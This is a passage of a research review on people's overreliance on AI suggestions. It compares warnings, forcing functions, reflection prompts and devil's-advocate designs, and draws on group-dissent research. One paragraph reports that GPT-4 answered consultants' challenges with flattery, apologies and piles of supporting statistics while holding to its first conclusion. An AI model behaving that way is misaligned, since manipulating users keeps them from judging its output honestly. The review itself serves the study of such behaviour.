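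| Experiment | What people read | Wrong suggestions followed | Later errors without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |

The warning about a 20% error rate more than halved overreliance in the first experiment, although the difference from no information was significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted part. In that half, overreliance didn't differ significantly between the message stressing the AI's errors and the one stressing its accuracy (p = 0.997), so the comparison doesn't support Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stressing errors works better.

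The general warning significantly reduced errors in the second experiment. In the third, the same warning made no significant difference while people had the AI's help. After the help was removed, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who had never had it, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly, so the third experiment is weak evidence that the warning had a lasting benefit.

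The warnings that worked seem to have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, since people rejected only about 1 to 2% of the right suggestions with or without a warning. By the break-even rule, the 20% warning and the general warning each raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the first two experiments, given that the AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples.

The task made it unusually easy for a warning to work, because the warning only had to make people look at a sample, and anyone who looked could usually see the answer. In the third experiment, people without the AI got only 4% of the ten critical samples wrong, so nearly all the errors in the other groups came from following the AI. A warning might help much less with a difficult diagnosis, where looking again doesn't reveal the answer.

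People without a warning also knew that the AI made mistakes. In the first experiment, they estimated its error rate at 22% (the actual rate was 17%), yet they followed 29% of its wrong suggestions. They made more errors on the critical samples in the second half of the AI-assisted part than in the first, while people who had read the 20% warning stayed cautious throughout. An early warning may therefore help by preventing a habit of following the AI.

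Other evidence on warnings is mixed. Vicente and Matute describe a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people still followed an AI's wrong suggestions after learning about its limitations. They also cite Kim and Song, who found that people accepted fewer suggestions when they knew the AI's accuracy, whether it was stated as 80% accuracy or a 20% error rate.

Lessons about AI are a longer form of warning. Puppart and Aru (2025) report that a short-term AI literacy intervention did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy intervention improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Regulating use is a broader outcome than rejecting wrong suggestions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

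### How to isolate the content

An experiment on the content of counter-arguments would have to keep everything else the same. Every group below would see the same suggestions and have the same time before answering:

| Group | What people see after the suggestion | What the comparison with the row above tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing new, but they must wait | |
| 2 | A sentence saying that this suggestion may be wrong | The reminder |
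| 3 | A generic objection that would fit any case, as long as a real one | Having an objection to read |
| 4 | An objection written for this case | The content |

A fifth group with no wait would show the effect of the delay. If the fourth group rejected more wrong suggestions than the third without rejecting more right ones, the content would have helped people tell right suggestions from wrong ones. The same model should write the objections and make the suggestions. Otherwise, the experiment might only show that consulting a better model helps.

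To test timing as well, the researchers could randomly choose which of these versions the person sees at each high-trust moment. Each comparison would then start from the same level of trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason's comparison of whole groups can't guarantee. The researchers should also count cases where the person and the AI initially made the same mistake.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Each group would need about 360 decisions on wrong suggestions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%, and more if decisions by the same person tend to be alike. In Srinivasan and Thomason's science task, a group of 30 people with the calibrated AI saw about 260 wrong suggestions, and only some of those came when trust was high.

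## Prompts that make the person find the objections

An interface can ask people to think of a counter-argument instead of showing them one. They then use what they know about the case, which may include things the AI lacks, and don't have to judge whether an objection written by a language model is real or invented. But looking for objections takes effort, and someone who doesn't know enough to recognise the error won't find it however long they look.

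People may also find objections to suggestions that are right. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, people with no remedy follow 14 wrong suggestions and 76 right ones. Suppose a prompt makes them look for objections, and they reject every suggestion to which they find one. If they find an objection to a share w of those wrong suggestions and a share r of those right ones, then:

change in correct decisions = 14w − 76r

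If people find objections to half of the wrong suggestions, they make 7 more correct decisions, but objecting to just over 9% of the right suggestions cancels that gain. A useful prompt therefore has to lead people to real flaws, and asking them to object to every suggestion could easily do harm.

### Considering the opposite

The idea is older than research on AI advice. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Students with no special instructions rated the study that agreed with them more highly and ended up more convinced of their original view. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference.

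The researchers told a third group to "consider the opposite" by asking themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These students showed neither bias. The instruction probably worked better than the appeal to be fair because it gave students something specific to do, whereas most people already think they are being fair.

A person checking an AI's suggestion could similarly ask whether its reasoning would convince them if it led to the other answer. None of the AI experiments below uses that exact instruction. The students also differed from most users of AI advice because they held strong views beforehand and had evidence for both sides.

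### Three ways to interrupt acceptance

Doctors use similar techniques called cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists, time-outs before a diagnosis, and explicit requests to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these techniques to AI advice. They argued that people rarely analyse each suggestion and its explanation, and instead form a general idea of when to follow the AI.

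They showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals. For each meal, the worker had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. One group worked without help. Two groups immediately saw a simulated AI's suggestions with explanations, and one of these also saw the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. The other three groups each had a forcing function:

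| Design | What people had to do |
|---|---|
| On demand | Click a button to see the suggestion and explanation |
| Update | Choose alone first, then see the suggestion and explanation |
| Wait | Wait 30 seconds for the suggestion and explanation |

The forcing functions significantly reduced overreliance compared with the two ordinary displays, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone.

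None of the three designs in Buçinca's experiment asked people for an objection. The experiment tested whether interrupting people helps when they can think about whatever they like. An interruption alone may mostly add doubt, since forcing functions can also make people follow fewer correct suggestions. Later work sometimes misdescribes the experiment, as when Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) write that it required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong.

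### Assumptions and what-if questions

Ghosh and colleagues tested prompts with more specific questions. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, GPT-4o had produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered their group's prompt, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted accepting a flawed plan or draft as overreliance.

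One group had to state the assumptions behind a particular step in the AI's output. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, a significant difference (p = 0.008). Combining the prompts brought no significant improvement. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance most effectively. But no prompt differed significantly from "Proceed" in this analysis, so it is unclear whether either prompt works better than asking no question.

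The statistical model in their appendix confuses matters further. It adjusts for differences between people and tasks, and gives these rates of accurate feedback:

| Prompt | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% |
| Both | 42% |
| None | 52% |
| What-if | 58% |

This order is the exact reverse of the one in the main results, where the assumptions group was the most accurate. The results by task are reversed too, with people less accurate on flawed plans in the main results but more accurate on them in the model. The most likely explanation is that the model predicts mistakes and the paper labels them as accuracy. If so, people made mistakes 33% of the time with the assumptions prompt and 52% without a prompt, which would be a large benefit. But the appendix reports both p = 0.002 and p = 0.33 for that comparison, so even this reading wouldn't settle whether the prompt helped.

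The assumptions prompt may work better than what-if questions because people use it to judge whether a step makes sense for the task. Imagining that a step fails shows people how important it is, but an important step can still be sound. In separate interviews, people who answered what-if questions often ended up checking the plan's logic anyway.

The assumptions prompt also gave people a lot of help. They could write their own answer or choose from options written by GPT-4o, one of which was a distractor. Those who chose an option only had to recognise an assumption rather than find one themselves. The prompt therefore falls between supplying a counter-argument and asking for one.

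### Written reasons

In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) left students to find the reasons themselves. Students in a university data science class had 20 minutes to write a short research proposal. GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal, following instructions to make four sound and four flawed. The flawed ones recommended an invented or misapplied theory with fake references, an irrelevant source of data, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

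In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a brief reason for each decision. The discrimination index in the table was calculated for this report from the average rates, as in the earlier examples.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
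| Discrimination index | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

Students who wrote reasons were significantly less likely to accept each of the four flawed suggestions. They accepted sound suggestions slightly more often, but this difference was not significant. Overreliance therefore fell by 24 percentage points with no sign of a rise in underreliance, one of the clearest improvements in telling flawed suggestions from sound ones in any of these experiments.

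The prompt's benefit might still not carry over to a very accurate AI. The estimate for sound suggestions is uncertain enough that the prompt could have reduced their acceptance by about 5 points. If it did, and if rejecting a sound suggestion is as bad as accepting an unsound one, the prompt would do more harm than good once more than about 83% of the suggestions were sound. Only half of the suggestions in the experiment were sound.

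Having students decide on each item separately didn't help by itself. In another group, 32.3% of students accepted the whole list with one click, almost the same share as accepted every item when deciding one by one. All students also saw a note that AI content can include mistakes.

Tao and colleagues point out that having to write a reason takes time and gives students a hint that some suggestions are bad. They argue that the hint is not the whole explanation, because suspicion should have made students reject sound suggestions as well. That seems right, but the extra time could still explain the result. Adding a group that spent as long writing about something else would test this possibility.

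The students' written reasons give some grounds for caution. When students accepted flawed suggestions, their most common reason was a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". Others relied on a general rule, such as that more evidence is always good, without considering whether this particular evidence was good. Some repeated the benefits the AI had claimed. Some students rejected suggestions just as thoughtlessly, pasting the same "Not really necessary" under every flawed one.

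Students also often rejected the invented theory for a poor reason. Only 14 of the written rejections mentioned that it might be false. In 24, students said that it contradicted their hypothesis or was unrelated to it, and 18 of those gave no other reason. Lord's students also rejected evidence because it contradicted their argument, before they considered the opposite. The students who did so here happened to be right, but they would also have rejected a genuine study that challenged them.

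The prompt asked for reasons for accepting as well as for rejecting, which may explain why students didn't reject more of the sound suggestions. To justify accepting a suggestion, a student had to look for its merits, whereas a prompt that asks only for objections gives people no reason to do so.

### Questions about the person's own reasoning

An AI can also criticise the person's reasoning without showing its own answer. Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, built a chatbot that does this for house price estimates. The person first explains their estimate. The system turns the explanation into a simple model and uses a second model, trained on house prices, to examine what happens to the argument when facts about the house change. For instance, if someone prices a house highly mainly because of its size, the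 system might find that size matters less than they think. The person has to reflect on the weak point before seeing suggested corrections, and never sees the AI's price.

This approach reduced overreliance when the AI was wrong but increased underreliance when it was right, compared with an AI that simply recommended a price. Withholding the AI's answer could cause both effects, since people can't copy a number they haven't seen. The devil's advocate in *Beyond Recommender*, which also withheld a recommendation, produced a similar trade-off. The experiment therefore supports using such a system mainly where the AI is often wrong or where copying its errors is especially harmful.

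The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research consultancy, tested a simpler reflective chatbot on 3,793 British and American adults. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), participants faced scenarios designed to provoke well-known biases. One group had no chatbot, and a second could choose to consult one. The other two groups had to send their chatbot at least one message. The third group's chatbot answered freely, while BIT had instructed the fourth group's to ask questions, such as what the person was assuming or how the problem would look from the opposite perspective.

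Three of the scenarios were:

- **Sunk cost:** people chose between a hotel room they had booked for a meeting and a better, free room, after paying either a large or a small non-refundable sum.
- **Outcome bias:** people chose a taxi route after the more reliable of two routes had either gone well or made a passenger miss a flight.
- **Decoy:** people chose between a cheap magazine subscription and an expensive one, with or without a third option that was clearly worse than the expensive one.

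The table shows by how many percentage points the irrelevant detail changed people's choices, using BIT's regression estimates. Smaller numbers mean less bias.

| Bias | No chatbot | Chatbot that answers | Reflective chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |

The chatbot that gave answers significantly changed all three biases, while the reflective chatbot, which asked questions, significantly changed none. The answering chatbot gave sound advice about the meeting room. On the subscriptions, it sometimes identified the decoy as a trick but still recommended the option the decoy was there to promote. People were better off with the answering chatbot when its advice was good, but apparently better off with the reflective one when that advice was bad.

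The reflective chatbot did significantly affect answers to the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about killing one person to save five. People's judgements of two versions of it became more alike. That may reflect more careful thought, but the dilemma has no agreed right answer to check against. When BIT later took the chatbots away and posed new sunk-cost and decoy problems, the groups didn't differ significantly, so there was no sign that the chatbot's questions had taught people a lasting habit.

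BIT measured biases and didn't give people deliberately wrong suggestions to catch, so its results bear only indirectly on overreliance. They suggest that general questions are a weaker remedy than Tao's requirement to give a reason for each decision.

### Asking the model to justify itself

Without a special interface, people who doubt a chatbot's answer usually ask it to explain or check that answer. This can produce support for the answer, even though it resembles a search for objections.

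Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check the output of GPT-4, a model from 2023, while choosing which of an invented company's clothing brands to recommend for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants asked questions or pushed back, GPT-4 often responded with more statistics and analysis to support its first conclusion. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to the working relationship.

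*Validating LLM Output?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of an article on the study, warns that the volume of unrequested data could lead users to override their own judgement. The logs record how GPT-4 responded when challenged, but newer models may respond differently. The logs also contain no evidence of how much better the consultants would have done by checking in some other way. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244. The smaller figure may cover only those who tried to check the output.

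The underlying problem doesn't depend on GPT-4's manners, though. A reply helps people judge a suggestion only if they would be more likely to get that reply when the suggestion is right than when it is wrong, or the other way round. In terms of odds:

odds of being right after the reply = odds before × P(reply if right) ÷ P(reply if wrong)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and, when asked to justify its answer, gives a convincing justification for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones. A convincing justification then raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to only 81%. The person has learned almost nothing but may feel reassured. Such similar rates are plausible, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically.

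Suppose the person asks for the best case against each answer, and finds it strong for 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. A strong case lowers the odds that the answer is right to 1 to 1, or 50%, and a weak one raises them to 8.5 to 1, or 89%. These numbers are invented. A model that argues equally well against every answer would be uninformative, as would one that always defends itself or gives in to every challenge. But asking for the opposing case at least gives the person something to compare with the original argument.

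Tao's students also had to produce justifications, with better results. The difference is that a student looking for a reason to accept a bad suggestion may notice that they can't find one, whereas a language model can nearly always supply one. Walsh reports that the researchers similarly recommend checking facts outside the chat and using separate AI systems to criticise the output and raise counterpoints.

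### Time, effort, dropout and dislike

Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, written reasons raised the median time spent deciding on eight suggestions from 120.5 to 296.6 seconds, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how many suggestions are flawed. The table is based on the assumption that the extra time and the 24-point fall in overreliance stay the same as the AI improves.

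| Share of suggestions that are flawed | Flawed suggestions avoided per 100 | Extra time for each one avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 4.8 | 8 minutes |
| 5% | 1.2 | 31 minutes |

Half an hour is worth spending to avoid a fabricated reference in a court brief, but not to avoid a clumsy sentence. Asking for reasons only when a suggestion is important or the AI's calibrated confidence is low would take much less time.

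Some prompts take little noticeable effort. Ghosh and colleagues found no significant difference in overall mental workload between their four groups, though people found the assumptions prompt less demanding than the two prompts together. But in Tian and colleagues' experiment, criticism of people's own reasoning increased their cognitive load.

BIT's experiment shows what happens when people are free to leave:

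| Group | Finished | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 94% | 5 min 59 s |
| Optional chatbot | 83% | 7 min 20 s |
| Required chatbot that answers | 70% | 9 min 49 s |
| Required reflective chatbot | 65% | 9 min 48 s |

Most of the dropout came from having to use a chatbot at all, and its replies took up to 10 seconds. The reflective questions account for at most 5 points of the dropout. The dropout also weakens BIT's other results, because those who finished tended to be younger, had higher incomes and were less likely to have a job than those who left. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse under the worst assumptions about those who left.

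People also tend to dislike the designs that work. In Buçinca's experiment, the designs that reduced overreliance most got the worst ratings, and people found them harder to use and trusted them less. Ratings were also a poor guide to effectiveness in Ghosh's experiment, where participants rated the combined prompts as significantly more helpful than either prompt alone, although combining them brought no significant improvement. According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but that difference wasn't significant, and six of the 12 people interviewed preferred the assumptions prompt while four preferred the what-if prompt.

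The benefits also vary from person to person. Forcing functions helped people more if they scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Tian and colleagues' system helped people more if they were very familiar with AI. Tao and colleagues suspect that written reasons mostly help students who already know the subject, but they couldn't check because their experiment was anonymous. People who dislike such a prompt at work can't drop out as BIT's participants did, but they can give a dismissive answer such as "Not really necessary" and continue.

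## Assigned dissent in human groups

Committees and boards used devil's advocates long before they had AI advice. A devil's advocate looks for objections on the group's behalf, and the other members then have to answer them. Research on these groups suggests what an AI might do well and badly in the same role.

### Task conflict and relationship conflict

Whether disagreement helps a group may depend on what its members disagree about. Jehn (1995), in *A Multimethod Examination of the Benefits and Detriments of Intragroup Conflict*, studied 105 work groups and management teams. She separated task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal tension between members. Two managers who draw different conclusions from the same sales figures have a task conflict, and if they also dislike each other, they have a relationship conflict too. In a questionnaire,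 she asked members how often people disagreed about the work, and how much anger and how many personality clashes there were.

Jehn found that task conflict hurt groups doing routine work. It did no harm in groups doing non-routine work and sometimes helped them, perhaps because it made members examine an option before agreeing on it. By 2000, management textbooks taught that task conflict is mostly useful and relationship conflict mostly harmful.

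De Dreu and Weingart (2003), in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, checked this claim against 30 studies and found that both task and relationship conflict were associated with worse performance. A larger meta-analysis of 116 studies by de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012; also a chapter of de Wit's 2013 thesis, *The paradox of intragroup conflict*) found this only for relationship conflict. Twelve years later, Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, repeated the analysis with about twice as many results. The table shows the average correlations with group performance, corrected for measurement error.

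| | De Dreu and Weingart | de Wit | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results pooled for task conflict | 25 | 95 | 208 |
| Task conflict | −0.23 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| Relationship conflict | −0.22 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

A correlation of −0.23 is modest. If conflict and performance both follow bell curves, about 43% of teams with above-average task conflict would perform above average, compared with 57% of other teams. With a correlation of −0.01, both figures would be about 50%.

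The difference between the 2003 and 2012 results for task conflict comes from the newer studies. When de Wit and his colleagues analyzed only the studies available at the time of the first meta-analysis, they found the same general pattern as De Dreu and Weingart. The larger set also included 23 studies of decision-making groups, compared with 5 in the older set. The correlation between task conflict and performance was also more favorable when researchers measured decision quality or financial results than when they used ratings of overall performance. De Wit suggests that conflict puts people in a bad mood, which makes them rate their group's work too harshly. Yuan and colleagues likewise found a more negative correlation when teams rated themselves. The averages in the table may therefore make task conflict look worse for decisions than it is.

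Later research has not supported some of the 2012 findings. In the 2012 data, task conflict was correlated with slightly better performance in top management teams (0.09) and worse performance in lower-level teams (−0.21), but Yuan and colleagues, using more data, found no clear difference between the two kinds of team.

Studies more consistently find that task conflict does less harm when it is less closely tied to relationship conflict. The two usually occur together, with a correlation of 0.54 in the 2003 meta-analysis. The correlation between task conflict and performance was −0.10 in studies where this link was weak and −0.35 in studies where it was strong. Both later meta-analyses found the same tendency. De Wit warns that this compares different studies, so it doesn't prove that a particular group would do better by keeping its arguments impersonal.

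Members also dislike task conflict, though less than relationship conflict. De Dreu and Weingart found that satisfaction correlated at −0.32 with task conflict and −0.54 with relationship conflict.

All the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis measured whatever conflict the groups happened to have. A failing group has more to argue about, so poor performance may cause conflict as well as result from it. Researchers therefore have to create disagreement to find out whether it improves decisions.

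### Devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan did this in a laboratory experiment, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). They gave groups a business case and one of three procedures for discussing it. For devil's advocacy, the group split in two and followed these steps:

1. One half agreed on a recommendation and wrote it down, together with the assumptions behind it.
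2. The other half, as devil's advocate, looked for everything wrong with the assumptions and the recommendation, and explained why the group shouldn't adopt them.
3. The first half revised its proposal to meet the criticism and presented it again.
4. The two halves repeated this until both could accept the assumptions, and then settled on a recommendation.

In a simpler version, which many organisations use, a single member attacks a proposal once the group has agreed on it.

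Dialectical inquiry also starts with a recommendation from one half of the group, but the other half must then draw up a rival plan based on opposing assumptions. The two sides debate until they agree on which assumptions are sound, then build a joint recommendation on those. Suppose a company is considering a factory abroad because wages there are low. A devil's advocate would give reasons why wages might rise. In dialectical inquiry, the other side would assume that they will rise and argue for automating the factory at home. Cosier calls requiring a rival plan the fundamental difference between the methods, and suggests that groups might get the benefits without one.

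In a consensus discussion, nobody has an assigned role. Members give their views and talk until they reach a decision that everyone can accept.

The AI remedies for individuals differ in a similar way. Reingold and colleagues' second model gave its own answer and the evidence for it, which is closer to dialectical inquiry. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations included lists of possible mistakes, which are closer to devil's advocacy.

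### Better plans, less satisfied members

In the 1986 experiment, groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working with their group and more accepting of its decision. These attitudes matter outside the laboratory, where the people who make a decision often have to carry it out.

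*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared what groups produced with the average quality of their members' individual work. Groups that used either conflict procedure did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups, which talked until everyone agreed, did not.

The loss of satisfaction may shrink with practice. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, followed middle managers as they used the procedures repeatedly. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again led to better decisions than consensus, and members reacted more favourably as they gained experience. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments with a business game in which participants were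 more satisfied with dialectical inquiry than with consensus or devil's advocacy.

The evidence is less clear on which conflict procedure is better. In the business game, dialectical inquiry left the simulated companies better placed for the long term. But in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, a study of only 25 groups, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found that devil's advocacy took longer but produced better assumptions, the reverse of the 1986 result.

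De Dreu and Weingart summarise Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the earlier experiments as showing that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. Much of this research used the "expert" approach as its baseline instead of consensus. In the expert approach, decision-makers get a recommendation that nobody challenges. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects...*, write that past research found both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry better than this approach. An unchallenged expert report is much like an AI's suggestion with a supporting rationale, so this comparison is more relevant to AI advice than the one with consensus.

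A devil's advocate who criticises an AI's suggestion will probably help less, for two reasons. First, a business case has no single right answer, so researchers have to rate the quality of each plan, and these ratings don't show how often criticism makes groups abandon a sound proposal. Second, the procedure lets the group revise its plan, so criticism can improve even a good one by exposing a weak detail. A group that gets a yes-or-no suggestion, such as whether to grant a loan, can only follow or reject it, so criticism can't improve a correct suggestion and may lead the group to reject it.

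### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, objects that playing the role of a dissenter doesn't have the same effect as actually disagreeing. She and her colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment. Each participant discussed a compensation case with people whose arguments the researchers had in fact written in advance. On the first ballot, participants learned that two others agreed with them that compensation should be low. A third person, B, either agreed too or argued for high compensation. When B argued for high compensation, some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B made the same arguments in both cases.

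Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, which the researchers counted and sorted into participants' own ideas and paraphrases of what they had read or heard. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view, rather than to think more widely. An assigned objection could therefore leave a group more attached to a wrong suggestion, because members practise defending it.

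The other experiment measured the number and quality of people's solutions. It compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. Sincere dissent worked better than all three. Varol (2018), summarising this research, writes that groups with an appointed devil's advocate differed little from groups with no dissenter.

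Even when people knew that the assigned advocate believed the position, the advocate's arguments had less effect than sincere dissent. A lack of belief therefore can't be the whole problem, and knowing that someone has been told to object may be enough to weaken the objection. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that you can't argue with someone who is pretending. An advocate has to keep objecting whatever the others say, so the group has less reason to look for a good answer than it would with a sincere dissenter, who might accept one.

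Nemeth's experiments measured thoughts and solutions, but people can have more ideas without making better choices. In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied one-sided information search, which means seeking mostly information that supports an option you already prefer. A hiring panel with a favourite candidate, for example, might call only the referees likely to praise her. The researchers put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members had independently preferred the same option, while in others, one had preferred a different option from the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate procedure.

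Real disagreement did more to prevent one-sided searches for information than devil's advocacy did. Confidence seemed to explain part of the effect, presumably because members who agree from the start feel surer and see less need to look for contrary evidence. But a sincere dissenter also has a reason to ask for information that supports their own preference, so the group may search more evenly even if the majority stays just as closed-minded.

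Sincere dissent can also improve the final choice. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only some of the facts, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them. Groups whose members all first preferred the same inferior candidate hardly ever chose the best one. Groups that disagreed at the start chose the best candidate more often, even when no member had first preferred that candidate.

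A dissenter can therefore help even when wrong, because the argument brings out facts that the others hadn't mentioned. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, wrong second opinions led individuals to reject correct AI suggestions. This kind of harm was less likely in the hiring experiment, because the groups that agreed at the start all agreed on a wrong choice. The experiment can't show how often dissent would lead a group away from a right choice.

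Assigned dissent helped in the strategy experiments but did little in Nemeth's. One plausible reason is that the strategy groups had to revise their proposal until the critics accepted it, whereas Nemeth's participants could read the objections and ignore them. If so, an assigned advocate needs a procedure that makes the group respond. Groups can't assign sincere dissent, because it requires a member who disagrees and is willing to say so.

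### Predictions for an AI advocate

Someone who argues against colleagues risks annoying them, even when everyone knows that the role was assigned. If an AI advocate raises the objections, no member has to take that risk, and the others have no colleague to resent. The group should then have less relationship conflict than one that hears the same criticism from a person. It would still have task conflict, and task conflict with little relationship conflict was the combination that looked least harmful in the meta-analyses. The benefit would be smaller if a member still had to take up the AI's objection before the group would discuss it.

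But the group may discount the AI's dissent because no one holds the view. A language model told to object would have argued against whichever answer the group preferred, and members who know this can dismiss its arguments without answering them. A second model that reaches a different answer without being told to disagree is closer to a sincere dissenter, although it has no stake in the decision. If authenticity matters for AI as it does for people, groups will probably take this model's objections more seriously than the same objections from an AI they know was told to disagree.

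## AI devil's advocates and a group's reliance on AI

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, found that groups were more likely than individuals to accept an AI's mistakes, even though only one member has to notice a mistake. They asked crowd workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each defendant, people saw eight facts, such as age and number of earlier crimes, and a suggestion from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that several American states have used. In the study, 93 people worked alone, while 92 groups of two or three discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed.

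| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed | 63% | 76% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | 53% | 68% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed significantly more of the AI's suggestions than individuals did, both correct and incorrect, but were not significantly more or less accurate. They followed correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones by 8 points, compared with 10 for individuals, so they were more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was right. By the break-even rule, this extra willingness improves accuracy when the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases in the pool, so this made little difference. If the AI had been right 80% of the time and people had behaved the same way, groups would have been about 7 points more accurate than individuals.

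The comparison isn't perfectly random, because 22 of the 93 individuals had been meant for groups but couldn't find partners within five minutes.

Majority voting explains little of the extra overreliance. If three people each independently followed 53% of the wrong suggestions, their majority would follow about 55%. Judging from the chat logs, a better explanation is that some groups used the AI to settle disagreements. One member wrote, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." This lets a group reach a decision without judging whether the suggestion is any good. A pair that always did this would reject a suggestion only when both members wanted to, so it would follow 78% of the wrong ones (1 − 0.47²).

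### An advocate in the chat room

A devil's advocate that argues against the AI's suggestion might make that question harder to avoid. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 350 people in 120 groups, again using predictions of reoffending. Each member made a prediction alone and then saw the AI's suggestion. The group discussed the case, everyone made a final prediction, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision.

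This time the researchers trained the AI themselves and deliberately biased it by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult crimes out of the training data. In the experiment, the AI was correct for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged eight cases, two of which involved these defendants, so the AI was correct about 56% of the time on average. Participants had reason to trust it more than they should, because they had practised on eight cases that included no such defendants and had seen the AI get 75% of them right.

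In 24 groups, people discussed the cases by themselves. The others had a devil's advocate played by GPT-3.5 in one of four versions:

| | Opening questions only | Throughout the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Against the AI's suggestion | 28 groups | 28 groups |
| Against the group's majority | 23 groups | 17 groups |

In the version with opening questions only, GPT-3.5 posted three short objections and then nothing more. One was "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" (RiskComp was the AI's name.) The interactive version checked every message a member wrote. It challenged the member's reasoning, in a sentence or two, only if the member was analysing the case and agreed with the position that GPT-3.5 had to oppose. Everyone knew that a language model was playing devil's advocate, so nobody could mistake its objections for sincere dissent.

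The advocate against the AI and the advocate against the majority often argued for the same answer. On a yes-or-no question, this happened whenever most members agreed with the AI. When most members disagreed with it, the advocate against the AI took the majority's side, and the advocate against the majority defended the AI's suggestion.

### What the standardised scores mean

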